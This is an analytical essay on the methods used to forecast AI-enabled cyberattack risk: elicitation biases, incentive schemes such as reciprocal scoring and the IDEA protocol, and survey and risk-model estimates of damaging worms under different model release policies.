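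A test about heart attacks supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29% of 90 students made this error.

New information may explain part of the gap in Istanbul. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland could reasonably decide, after reading about it, that a break in relations was more likely than they had thought. But this cannot explain errors by people who see both versions. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second group. The error is much less common when people estimate how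 many men out of 100 fall into each group.

A conditional forecast does not have to obey the same limit. The chance of a worm given Elite Exploit Uplift, the test result assumed in the GovAI study, can properly be higher than the overall chance of a worm. But describing one scenario in much more causal detail than the other can bias the comparison between them. If a vivid description of AI-assisted hackers raises a respondent's conditional forecast by half, and the brief description of a world without further AI progress has no such effect, a risk ratio that should be 2 comes out as 3. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning respondents a short or long version of the capability scenario.

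Splitting an event into parts can also raise its probability. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) starts from the idea that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that each description brings to mind. Listing the parts of A usually increases its support. In one of their experiments, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

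Suppose "a catastrophic cyberattack" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophic cyberattack" has 19, which gives a probability of 5%. A second questionnaire divides the attack into worms, attacks on cloud providers and attacks on power grids. If each has a support of 0.8, the total is 2.4 and the probability rises to about 11%, even though the respondents have learned nothing new. We can't tell from the theory which answer is more accurate. The 5% may be too low because respondents forgot about power grids, or the 11% may be too high because they gave each route too much attention.

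Philip Tetlock found the same pattern among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards, many gave the possible futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The experts with a flexible, self-critical style of thinking, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities most. An open-minded panel may therefore be especially likely to inflate its probabilities after imagining different cyberattacks.

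Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities. They also note that a plan made of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. People may therefore overestimate the chance that a detailed attack plan will succeed and underestimate the chance that some attack will succeed by any route. One precaution is to ask respondents for the total probability as well as the probabilities of the parts, show them any mismatch and let them decide which figure to change.

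Training can improve forecasts somewhat. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a training module about common errors of judgement in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The module took less than an hour and improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained control group. This gain is across all the questions, so it does not measure how much the training reduced the effects of vivid detail.

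### Very small probabilities

People have little practice in telling a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from FRI, people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but overestimate its probability when asked to think about it. A survey on cyber catastrophe may therefore cause overestimates, because it asks people to think about an unlikely event.

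During its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also surveyed members of the public. The public's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when FRI asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages, as readers discuss in the comments below FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A change of that size would turn a forecast of 1% into one in 100 million.

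The odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, so the result does not separate the effect of the odds from the effect of the examples. Familiar risks give people a sense of scale, but they can also anchor their estimates. Someone who has just read about the chance of being killed by lightning may give a lower number than someone who has just read about a coin toss. One reader proposed testing this by pairing percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones.

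An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's experts, because most of them had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that even a shift of three orders of magnitude among superforecasters would make an enormous difference. The employee added that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied" and that FRI had begun a project on it.

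This problem affects some cyber forecasts more than others. A respondent estimating the chance that a cyberattack kills a tenth of humanity is probably working with tiny probabilities, while one who gives a 5% chance to a worm causing $10 billion in damage is not. Small errors in the estimated probability without the capability can also distort a risk ratio. If the true probabilities are 2% with the capability and 0.4% without it, the ratio is 5. A respondent who can only enter whole percentages must record the 0.4% as either 0%, which makes the ratio undefined, or 1%, which makes it 2.

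In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists had to supply a large number of conditional probabilities for a medical model. The researchers wrote the questions in mathematical notation and gave the doctors an ordinary probability scale, a line marked only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors had difficulty with the notation and felt that the line gave them little guidance. When several answers went on the same line, they also seemed to space their marks to look neat.

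The researchers also had the doctors imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics and estimate how many would have another feature. This makes the condition concrete, but 100 cases are too few for a risk below 1%. A cyber survey could instead use 10,000 possible versions of the coming year. Having the doctors compare lotteries took too long for thousands of questions and often involved situations they found very hard to imagine.

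Format seems to matter less for more ordinary quantities. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, people predicted the results of three studies in development economics. The researchers randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the sliders and whether people used a slider or typed a number. These changes generally had little effect on the forecasts. This is reassuring about survey design in general, but it is weak evidence about how format affects estimates of risks as small as one in 10,000.

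Researchers can also fix the probability and ask for the quantity. For example, they might ask what level of damage the worst worm of the year has only a 5% chance of exceeding, instead of asking for the chance that a worm does over $10 billion of damage. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares this "quantile" format with the usual one, using simulations and survey responses from 1,147 people who completed five surveys. The quantile format lets respondents state very large losses in dollars, but they still have to understand what a 5% chance means.

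### Paying for answers that nobody can score yet

Prizes for accuracy encourage effort when the answer will soon be known. Reciprocal scoring is meant to create the same incentive for questions that won't resolve soon, or ever. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

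A hypothetical example illustrates the main weakness of rewarding forecasters for matching each other. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. Any of these answers can be stable, because a forecaster who gives a different answer from the others loses the prize. But if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, the others have to do it too.

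A more general version gives each forecaster the payoff

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ the true value, f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) the cost of effort e. The weight α reflects how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the group. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her estimate of θ and the forecast she expects from the others. The model assumes that each person's evidence is noisy but unbiased, so she expects the others' forecasts to centre on the truth too. Both considerations therefore lead her to report her honest estimate. Effort makes the evidence less noisy, so a larger prize should improve forecasts. The assumption that evidence is unbiased fails if everyone has learned from the same misleading report.

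Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online to predict ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed checks or rushed. They randomly assigned them to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, measured by Brier scores, the second could win $100 for predictions close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a draw for $100 regardless of accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with prizes for accuracy.

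In the results below, lower scores are better, and the control group's mean is set at zero. The main measure uses only each person's middle estimate, while the second uses all five points of the distribution each person gave.

| Group | People | Median score, main measure | Median score, second measure | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
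| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). On the second, the Brier group did slightly better (p = 0.03). Both groups did better than the control group on each measure. The first result is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting events, at least for a month. It does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because the average scores differed (−0.12 for the reciprocal group and −0.18 for the Brier group).

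In this experiment, participants tried to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. In a cyber survey about a hypothetical AI model, neither team's forecasts may ever be tested against real outcomes, so the method would depend entirely on each team's trust in the other's skill and effort.

The second study in *Reciprocal Scoring* is closer to a question about AI safeguards. Two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then assuming that the government immediately imposed one of 11 policies or one of two combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged and that their recommendations hold up in hindsight. Most of the scenarios never happened, so nobody can score those forecasts the way the researchers scored the forecasts of temperatures and oil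 prices. The baseline left open whether the government would adopt the policy later, so the difference between the two forecasts measures only the effect of acting immediately.

Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't does best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, such as one in an obscure foreign-language article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But this would not work for an AI company's unpublished test results. If each opponent had only a 0.1% chance of learning those, there would be a 95% chance that nobody on the other team knew them.

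In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. It is too early to conclude that the lower forecasts are better. FRI is treating skill at predicting others' views as a possible early sign of reliability on long-range questions, and plans to compare it with accuracy as the tournament's questions resolve over the coming decades.

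### The IDEA protocol

Some researchers rely on the procedure, rather than prizes, to improve the answers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the IDEA protocol to estimate the parts of their cyber risk models. IDEA is a modified Delphi method whose name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Experts read the question and the background material, do their own research and privately give a first set of estimates.
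2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows them the group's anonymous answers. They compare evidence, question outlying answers and clear up different readings of the question, but do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them.

To estimate a quantity such as the damage from an attack, experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. Starting with the extremes encourages them to consider why the value could be low or high before they settle on a single number. Murray and colleagues record a most likely value and a confidence interval for each part of a model.

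Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts have to rescale their ranges before combining them. Suppose an expert's best estimate of the damage is $4 billion, with a range of $2.5 billion to $13 billion and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives $2 billion to $16 billion. This assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which keeps the calculation simple but may understate the chance of extreme losses.

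Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which estimated 14 future outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Judged against the actual outcomes, the pooled estimates almost always did better than individual estimates. Discussion improved individual and group judgements, partly by removing ambiguity in the questions.

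Averaging forecasts helps because the Brier penalty for the average forecast equals the forecasters' average penalty minus the variance of their forecasts. The average forecast can therefore never have a higher penalty than the forecasters' average penalty, though it can do worse than the best forecaster. Suppose three forecasters give an attack probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20%, and no attack happens. Their penalties are 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.0400, an average of 0.0143. The average forecast is 9%, with a penalty of 0.0081. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as overestimating the probability of a vivid scenario.

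Discussion does not always have much effect. In the XPT, few people changed their minds, even among the most active, although the Forecasting Research Institute paid participants for persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. One remembered working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought that written comments were a poor way to discuss such complex subjects and wanted calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. These are recollections rather than controlled comparisons, but they suggest that the usefulness of discussion depends on how well participants can exchange views.

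The researchers in the reef study could also observe the outcomes, which isn't possible for many parts of a cyber risk model. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues write that the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts still hinders one common type of risk model. If someone is well calibrated, events they give a 10% chance, for example, happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many resolved questions. A panel on AI-enabled attacks could answer some short-term cyber questions alongside the hypothetical ones, which would at least show whether its members were badly overconfident about the near future.

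## Surveys that assume a capability test has been passed

FRI's 2025 survey on biological risk is a close precedent for the GovAI worm study, as it also used test results as its conditions. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave a baseline forecast and then considered 13 capability scenarios, each a hypothetical test result obtained in early 2026.

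The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists' answers were similar. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that a follow-up study found AI had already reached that level, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

The mitigation scenarios started from a different condition, that AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first was that AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the second was that the law requires firms selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together the safeguards removed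 about nine-tenths of the forecast increase over the baseline. Because the 0.4% forecast assumes both safeguards, readers cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

Screening purchases can work even against an attacker with an unrestricted model, because the attacker still has to buy materials. Someone writing a computer worm doesn't need to buy anything comparable, so the nearest equivalent to screening is repairing flawed software before anyone attacks it. Respondents to the GovAI worm survey disagreed about whether defenders would have enough time to do this.

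### Who answered the worm survey

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey as a pilot, in partnership with FRI. They invited 33 people by email and paid participants an average of about $700. They chose experts who knew about cybersecurity and AI's effects on it, and who were available and easy to reach. Before the main survey, a small group answered draft questions in two rounds, and the researchers reworded the questions based on how the group had understood them.

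The main survey had two waves, which differed in more than their dates:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July–August 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 13 |
| Experts | 8, including 2 who answered a shorter version | 4 |
| Attackers' capability and willingness | Over three months | Over twelve months |
| Direct forecasts of damage | Yes | No |
| Effects of release policies | Yes | No |

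The researchers held the second wave to refine the questions and to let respondents consider a new Anthropic report on the misuse of its models in cyberattacks. Both waves ended before Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits. The direct forecasts are older, from the summer of 2025.

Everyone received a 16-page briefing. It left out the authors' own probabilities, which might have pulled the answers towards them.

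The median respondents did not expect Elite Exploit Uplift until around 2030, so they had to imagine it arriving about five years early. They could reasonably suppose that AI in that world would also be much better at helping defenders find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti's risk model leaves out any benefit to defence, but in the direct forecasts each respondent could decide how much to allow for it.

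### Two worms since 2009

WannaCry and NotPetya, the only data-damaging worms since 2009 to have done at least $1 billion of damage, give a rough check on the forecasts. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if the rate has been constant, the chance of such a worm is around 13% a year and the expected damage is on the order of $1 billion a year.

Two attacks are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if WannaCry and NotPetya had been independent, a standard 95% interval would run from one attack every 66 years to nearly one every two years. But both resulted from the same unusual leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea used one of those tools to launch WannaCry four weeks later, and Russia launched NotPetya in June. The annual chance of another worm therefore depends heavily on the chance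 of another leak, or of something with the same effect.

Halstead and Righetti argue that AI could have the same effect as the leak. They think most attackers lacked elite exploits before it, and that the sudden supply led to two worms within about ten weeks. Prices support this view, since brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, and governments are among the buyers. There are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers working alone. If they could write such exploits, the large supply would make the price collapse.

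The leak also provides some evidence that building a worm is hard even for people who already have the exploits, at least in a hurry. The tools were public, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang released a comparable worm in the months before most users had patched their machines. Even North Korea's worm contained serious errors.

The damage estimates are as uncertain as the rate. The one academic study of NotPetya that Halstead and Righetti found estimates $1.8 billion of losses at firms the worm hit and $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. The total could be too high, because rival firms may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because the study leaves out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. Adding Ukraine and other victims brings the total to about $17 billion. An estimate that starts instead from a Ukrainian minister's claim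 about the cost to the country's economy is $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion, which is also the threshold in their main survey question. For WannaCry, they consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

A future worm could do more harm. WannaCry slowed sharply after seven hours, when a researcher triggered an off switch in its code. A simple extrapolation, which assumes that it kept growing at the same pace for 13 more hours and that no machine was repaired, gives $3.9 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because a worm slows down as it runs out of machines to infect, defenders respond, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when further machines fail. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion, and take $150 billion as a rough upper bound. Because defences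 have improved since 2017, even that much damage may be near the limit of what is feasible.

### From attackers to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti built a risk model with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimate capability, the probability that an actor in the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year, and willingness, the probability that at least one actor in the class would do so if able. The annual chance of an attack from class i is

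pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The two parts of capability are writing an elite exploit and completing the rest of the worm once an exploit is available. The table uses the paper's median estimates for a world without further AI progress. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Attacker class | Can write an elite exploit | Can complete the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of attack in a year |
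|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

To combine the classes, the model first finds the chance that none of them attacks, then subtracts it from 1:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

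The symbol ∏ means the product of all the terms. Here the chance of no attack is about 95.8%, so the chance of at least one is 4.2%. Adding the last column instead would double-count years with attacks from two classes, though the difference is slight with numbers this small. If the average major worm cost $30 billion, an invented figure, the expected damage would be 4.2% of that, or about $1.3 billion a year.

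The model stops at the first major worm because its consequences are hard to predict. The worm might frighten companies into improving their security, as the outbreaks of the early 2000s did, or inspire imitators.

Estimating an actor's willingness to attack largely means judging its motives. Lone hackers have launched destructive worms before, and with about a million hobbyists, it is very likely that at least one would do so again. Criminal teams have more to lose than lone hackers. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about ten million machines, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Most states have little reason to cause indiscriminate damage, which can also hit their own companies and allies. Russia's NotPetya attack, for example, also hit Russian companies.

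Respondents disagreed with the authors most about the organised attackers. Applying the same arithmetic to the survey medians gives these annual chances:

| Source of the attack | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and lone professionals | Under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of 10 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State teams of 100 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
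| Any class | 4% | 38% | 26% |

These totals are only illustrative, because they combine medians, while the study used simulations over ranges of values. They still show where the groups disagree. Most of the risk in the experts' total comes from the strongest states, because the median expert put the chance that at least one would be willing at 35%, compared with the authors' 3%. The risk in the superforecasters' total comes mostly from criminal or terrorist teams and second-tier states. The historical rate of about 13% is well above the authors' total and well below the other two.

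### Adding AI to the model

Elite Exploit Uplift mainly changes the row for professionals working alone, who are numerous and relatively willing. In an invented example, AI raises their chance of writing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and nothing else changes. Their chance of attacking becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, and the total for all classes rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also raises their chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to 80%, their chance of attacking becomes 17% and the total rises to about 20%.

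The difference between 5.8% and 20% depends entirely on the work that the test does not measure. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably help with the rest, since both draw on general programming skill. A developer could check this by testing, in a safe environment, whether moderately skilled people can complete the other steps.

In the authors' own results, Elite Exploit Uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude. Respondents estimated only capability and willingness, and the authors supplied the damage figures, which they thought depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking.

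The model may understate the effect of uplift because it treats every actor in a class as equally capable, so that in effect they all succeed or fail together. But under Elite Exploit Uplift, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers succeed and the others do not. Suppose 50 lone professionals are willing to attack, and each has an independent 2% chance of being able to (25% × 8%). The chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The model's method gives at most 2%, however many willing attackers there are. The real chance probably falls in between, because hackers use the same AI and face the same defences. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to estimate the number of actors in each class separately.

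The condition also leaves out some routes to the same harm. Expert reviewers pointed out that a damaging worm might not need an elite exploit. If AI made such worms practical first, the risk could rise before any model passed the test.

### The direct forecasts

Respondents in the first wave also forecast the risk as a whole. These forecasts can account for routes that the model misses, but they give less insight into the reasoning. The baseline percentages below are the reported forecasts divided by the reported factors of increase.

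| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Risk ratio | 3.5 | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms with no further AI progress | About $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

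The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the risk ratio but not on the level of risk. The capability adds 29 percentage points to the median expert's forecast and 10 to the median superforecaster's. Since each of these worms does at least $10 billion of damage, the capability adds at least $2.9 billion a year in expected damage by the experts' forecast and $1 billion by the superforecasters'. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard needs this absolute difference, which can't be read from the risk ratio alone.

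Respondents gave several reasons for the increase. Elite exploits would remove the main obstacle for lone professionals, who are numerous and less restrained than states. Less skilled attackers might also cause enormous damage by accident, through poor targeting. Others thought that AI able to give individuals such exploits would make criminal teams and states more dangerous too. Several expected the danger to be especially high just after the capability appeared, before defenders caught up.

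The forecasts of total damage are harder to believe. Respondents gave probabilities for different ranges of damage, such as $100 million to $1 billion, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage and added up the results. Respondents could then change the total if they disagreed with it, but their baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion are still at least ten times the historical average of about $1 billion a year.

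Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible and give more weight to their other estimates. There have been only two large worms since 2009, and smaller ones cannot easily account for the rest of the damage the baselines imply. Worms spread exponentially, so the largest few should cause most of the damage.

The historical average is not conclusive, because a short record can easily miss a rare disaster. A worm that costs $150 billion and has a 2% chance of occurring each year adds $3 billion to the expected annual damage, yet there is a 72% chance of seeing none in 16 years. But adding $15 billion would require a 10% annual chance, and the chance of seeing none in 16 years would then be only about 19%.

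The direct forecasts also fit poorly with each other. If worms causing more than $10 billion in damage accounted for nearly all of the expected damage, the experts' 12% chance of such a worm and $15 billion in total expected damage would imply an average of $125 billion per worm. The superforecasters' 5% and $10 billion would imply $200 billion, more than Lloyd's worst scenario. This check is approximate because it combines medians, but the gap is large. When the authors instead used the baseline probabilities with their own damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, they got expected damage of $2.4 billion for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters.

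Very small probabilities may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Using the range's midpoint of $5.5 trillion, that chance contributes $5.5 billion, more than half of the $10 billion total. Using the geometric midpoint of $3.2 trillion, it contributes $3.2 billion, about a third. A respondent who meant one in 10,000 but entered one in 1,000 would add billions of dollars to their total.

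Dividing the conditional damage by the baseline gives ratios of about 4.5 for the experts and 3.3 for the superforecasters. If respondents exaggerated both figures by the same factor, the ratios would still be right, but the dollar increases of $52 billion and $23 billion would be too high. Those increases are also far above the $1 billion to $10 billion from the risk model. The ratios and the risk model are therefore safer to use than the dollar increases.

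### Three ways to release the same model

All of these forecasts assume the study's default policy, open weights without safeguards. First-wave respondents were also asked how the risk of a $10 billion worm, still assuming Elite Exploit Uplift, would change under the two mitigation scenarios: a closed model with safeguards, and a four-month head start for defenders.

Halstead and Righetti assume the closed model is secured well enough to stop most moderate efforts by individual hackers to steal it. During the head start, the public gets only the closed version, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers get a version that does not refuse requests. The developer then releases the open weights, without safeguards.

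The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either alternative would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected very little reduction. A policy would have to cut the risk by about 70% on the experts' figures, and by two-thirds on the superforecasters', to return it to its level without further AI progress.

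This design avoids much of the confounding described earlier, in which a safeguard appears dangerous because developers adopt it when risks seem high. Respondents assume the same AI capability under every policy, so they learn little more about how dangerous a model is from its developer's decision to close it. But the closed policy covers frontier models in general, and a world in which every leading developer keeps its models closed probably has different laws and politics from one with open releases. The forecasts therefore cannot show what one company would achieve by closing its own model while a competitor publishes an equally capable one.

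Respondents generally expected the closed model's safeguards to work best against hobbyists and lone professionals, and thought more sophisticated attackers could get around them. Monitoring use on the developer's servers might expose suspicious patterns, but a legitimate security researcher's use can look much like a criminal's. Many also worried that a capable group would steal the model, remove its restrictions and sell exploits to others. If even one group succeeded, lone hackers could bypass the safeguards by buying its exploits.

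The value of the closed model therefore depends on who would carry out the attacks. As a made-up example, suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the additional attacks by lone hackers and none of those by teams or states. The policy then removes 72% of the added risk if lone hackers account for 80% of it, but only 18% if they account for 20%. Respondents who disagreed about who the attackers would be had good reason to disagree about this policy too.

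Restrictions also hinder defence, because a refusal can stop a company from finding flaws in its own software, just as it can stop a criminal. Open release gives attackers and defenders full use of the model, so the safest policy depends partly on which side can use it faster. Halstead and Righetti consider that unsettled.

The head start is meant to favour defenders. Whether four months is enough depends on how quickly they can find flaws, software makers can write patches (updates that fix the flaws), and users can install them. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of patches for widely used software reach users' machines within half a month to three months. If it takes half a month, patches published up to three and a half months into the head start will be on most machines in time, but if it takes three months, only patches from the first month will be. AI may speed up the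 discovery and repair of flaws, but it does less to get people to install updates.

Several respondents doubted that defenders could manage this. Defenders have a lot of software to protect, and the model might find so many flaws that it would be hard to decide which to fix first. Some also argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model for as long as they liked.

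The one-year window may make the head start look more effective than it is. If the developer begins the head start on 1 January 2026, the open model is available for only eight months of that year. Suppose the model adds no risk during the first four months and adds it evenly after that. The superforecasters' 15% would fall to about 12% even if defenders fixed no flaws, because a third of the added risk would move into 2027. If most of the danger comes soon after release, as Halstead and Righetti expect, the dangerous months would fall within 2026 with or without the head start, and only the repairs would reduce the risk. A question covering the first twelve months after open release would separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the delay.

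### How much the answers can support

The most obvious weakness is the small number of respondents. If the eight experts in the first wave were a random sample of all such experts, a 95% confidence interval for the median view of the whole group would have to run from their lowest answer to their highest. With the four experts in the second wave, even the full range would give only 87.5% confidence. For the 13 superforecasters, a narrower interval, from their third-lowest answer to their third-highest, is enough for 95% confidence.

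These ranges were often very wide. Both experts and superforecasters gave estimates of willingness from close to 0% to over 60% for every class of attacker. Some experts thought that second-tier states such as North Korea had a 1–5% chance of being able to write elite exploits, while others put the chance above 50%. Adding or removing one expert could have moved some medians considerably.

The experts were not a random sample either. Halstead and Righetti recruited people they could easily reach, and they warn that this group may not represent the field. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. Experts who already considered worms a plausible danger may have been more willing to take part. A larger survey that recruited experts in the same way would have narrower intervals but could have the same bias.

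The broad agreement between the authors and the respondents is weaker support than it seems. Where evidence about capability was thin, as it was for criminal teams and second-tier states, the authors moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey. Every version of the risk model also uses the authors' damage figures. Both choices help explain why the results mostly fall within a factor of ten of one another.

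Another objection is that nobody will score most of these answers. The researchers paid respondents for their time, and the main questions depended on a test result that few expected soon. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues described earlier, people whose reward did not depend on accuracy spent less time on their forecasts and did worse. That experiment recruited members of the public online, so the effect may be smaller among specialists and superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring could have provided an incentive, but the experts would have been trying to match the median of only a handful of colleagues.

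Respondents also could not discuss their answers with each other or with the authors. Halstead and Righetti suggest using a Delphi method next time, and they would now share the full report, including their own estimates. These changes would risk anchoring respondents but make it easier to see why they disagreed. Suppose one expert gives second-tier states a 3% chance of writing an elite exploit and another gives them 60%. The first may know something about North Korea that the second does not, or one may be thinking of what those states can develop themselves and the other of what they can buy.

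## Models that break an attack into estimated steps

Halstead and Righetti divided the risk of a worm into capability, willingness and damage. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, divides attacks much more finely, so that experts can judge one step at a time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the nine cyberattack models mentioned in the first section. Each model estimates the expected damage per year as

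number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The scenario defines AI capability by a benchmark result. Experts assume attackers have unrestricted access to an AI that can solve a certain hacking task and all easier ones. They then estimate how each part of the formula would change from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. The GovAI survey's baseline instead assumed no AI progress beyond 2025, so risk ratios from the two studies measure different things.

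### Building a model

The researchers first choose who attacks whom, and how. They rank attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top units of the most capable states. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they keep scenarios that are realistic, have historical precedents and are likely to change with AI.

| Attackers | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Smaller firms and regional banks |
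| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Data-rich organisations |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Small and medium firms |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Small and medium firms |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Large firms |
| Leading state hackers | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
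| Leading state hackers | Sabotage | Major electricity company |
| Top state unit | Espionage | Aerospace and weapons contractor |

The first six are mostly crimes for money, and their damage adds up over many victims. The attack on a major electricity company comes closest to the catastrophes in earlier sections, cutting power to about a million customers and causing billions of dollars in losses. Expected annual damage can therefore rise without a rise in the chance of a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. They also think experts find it hard to allow for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average.

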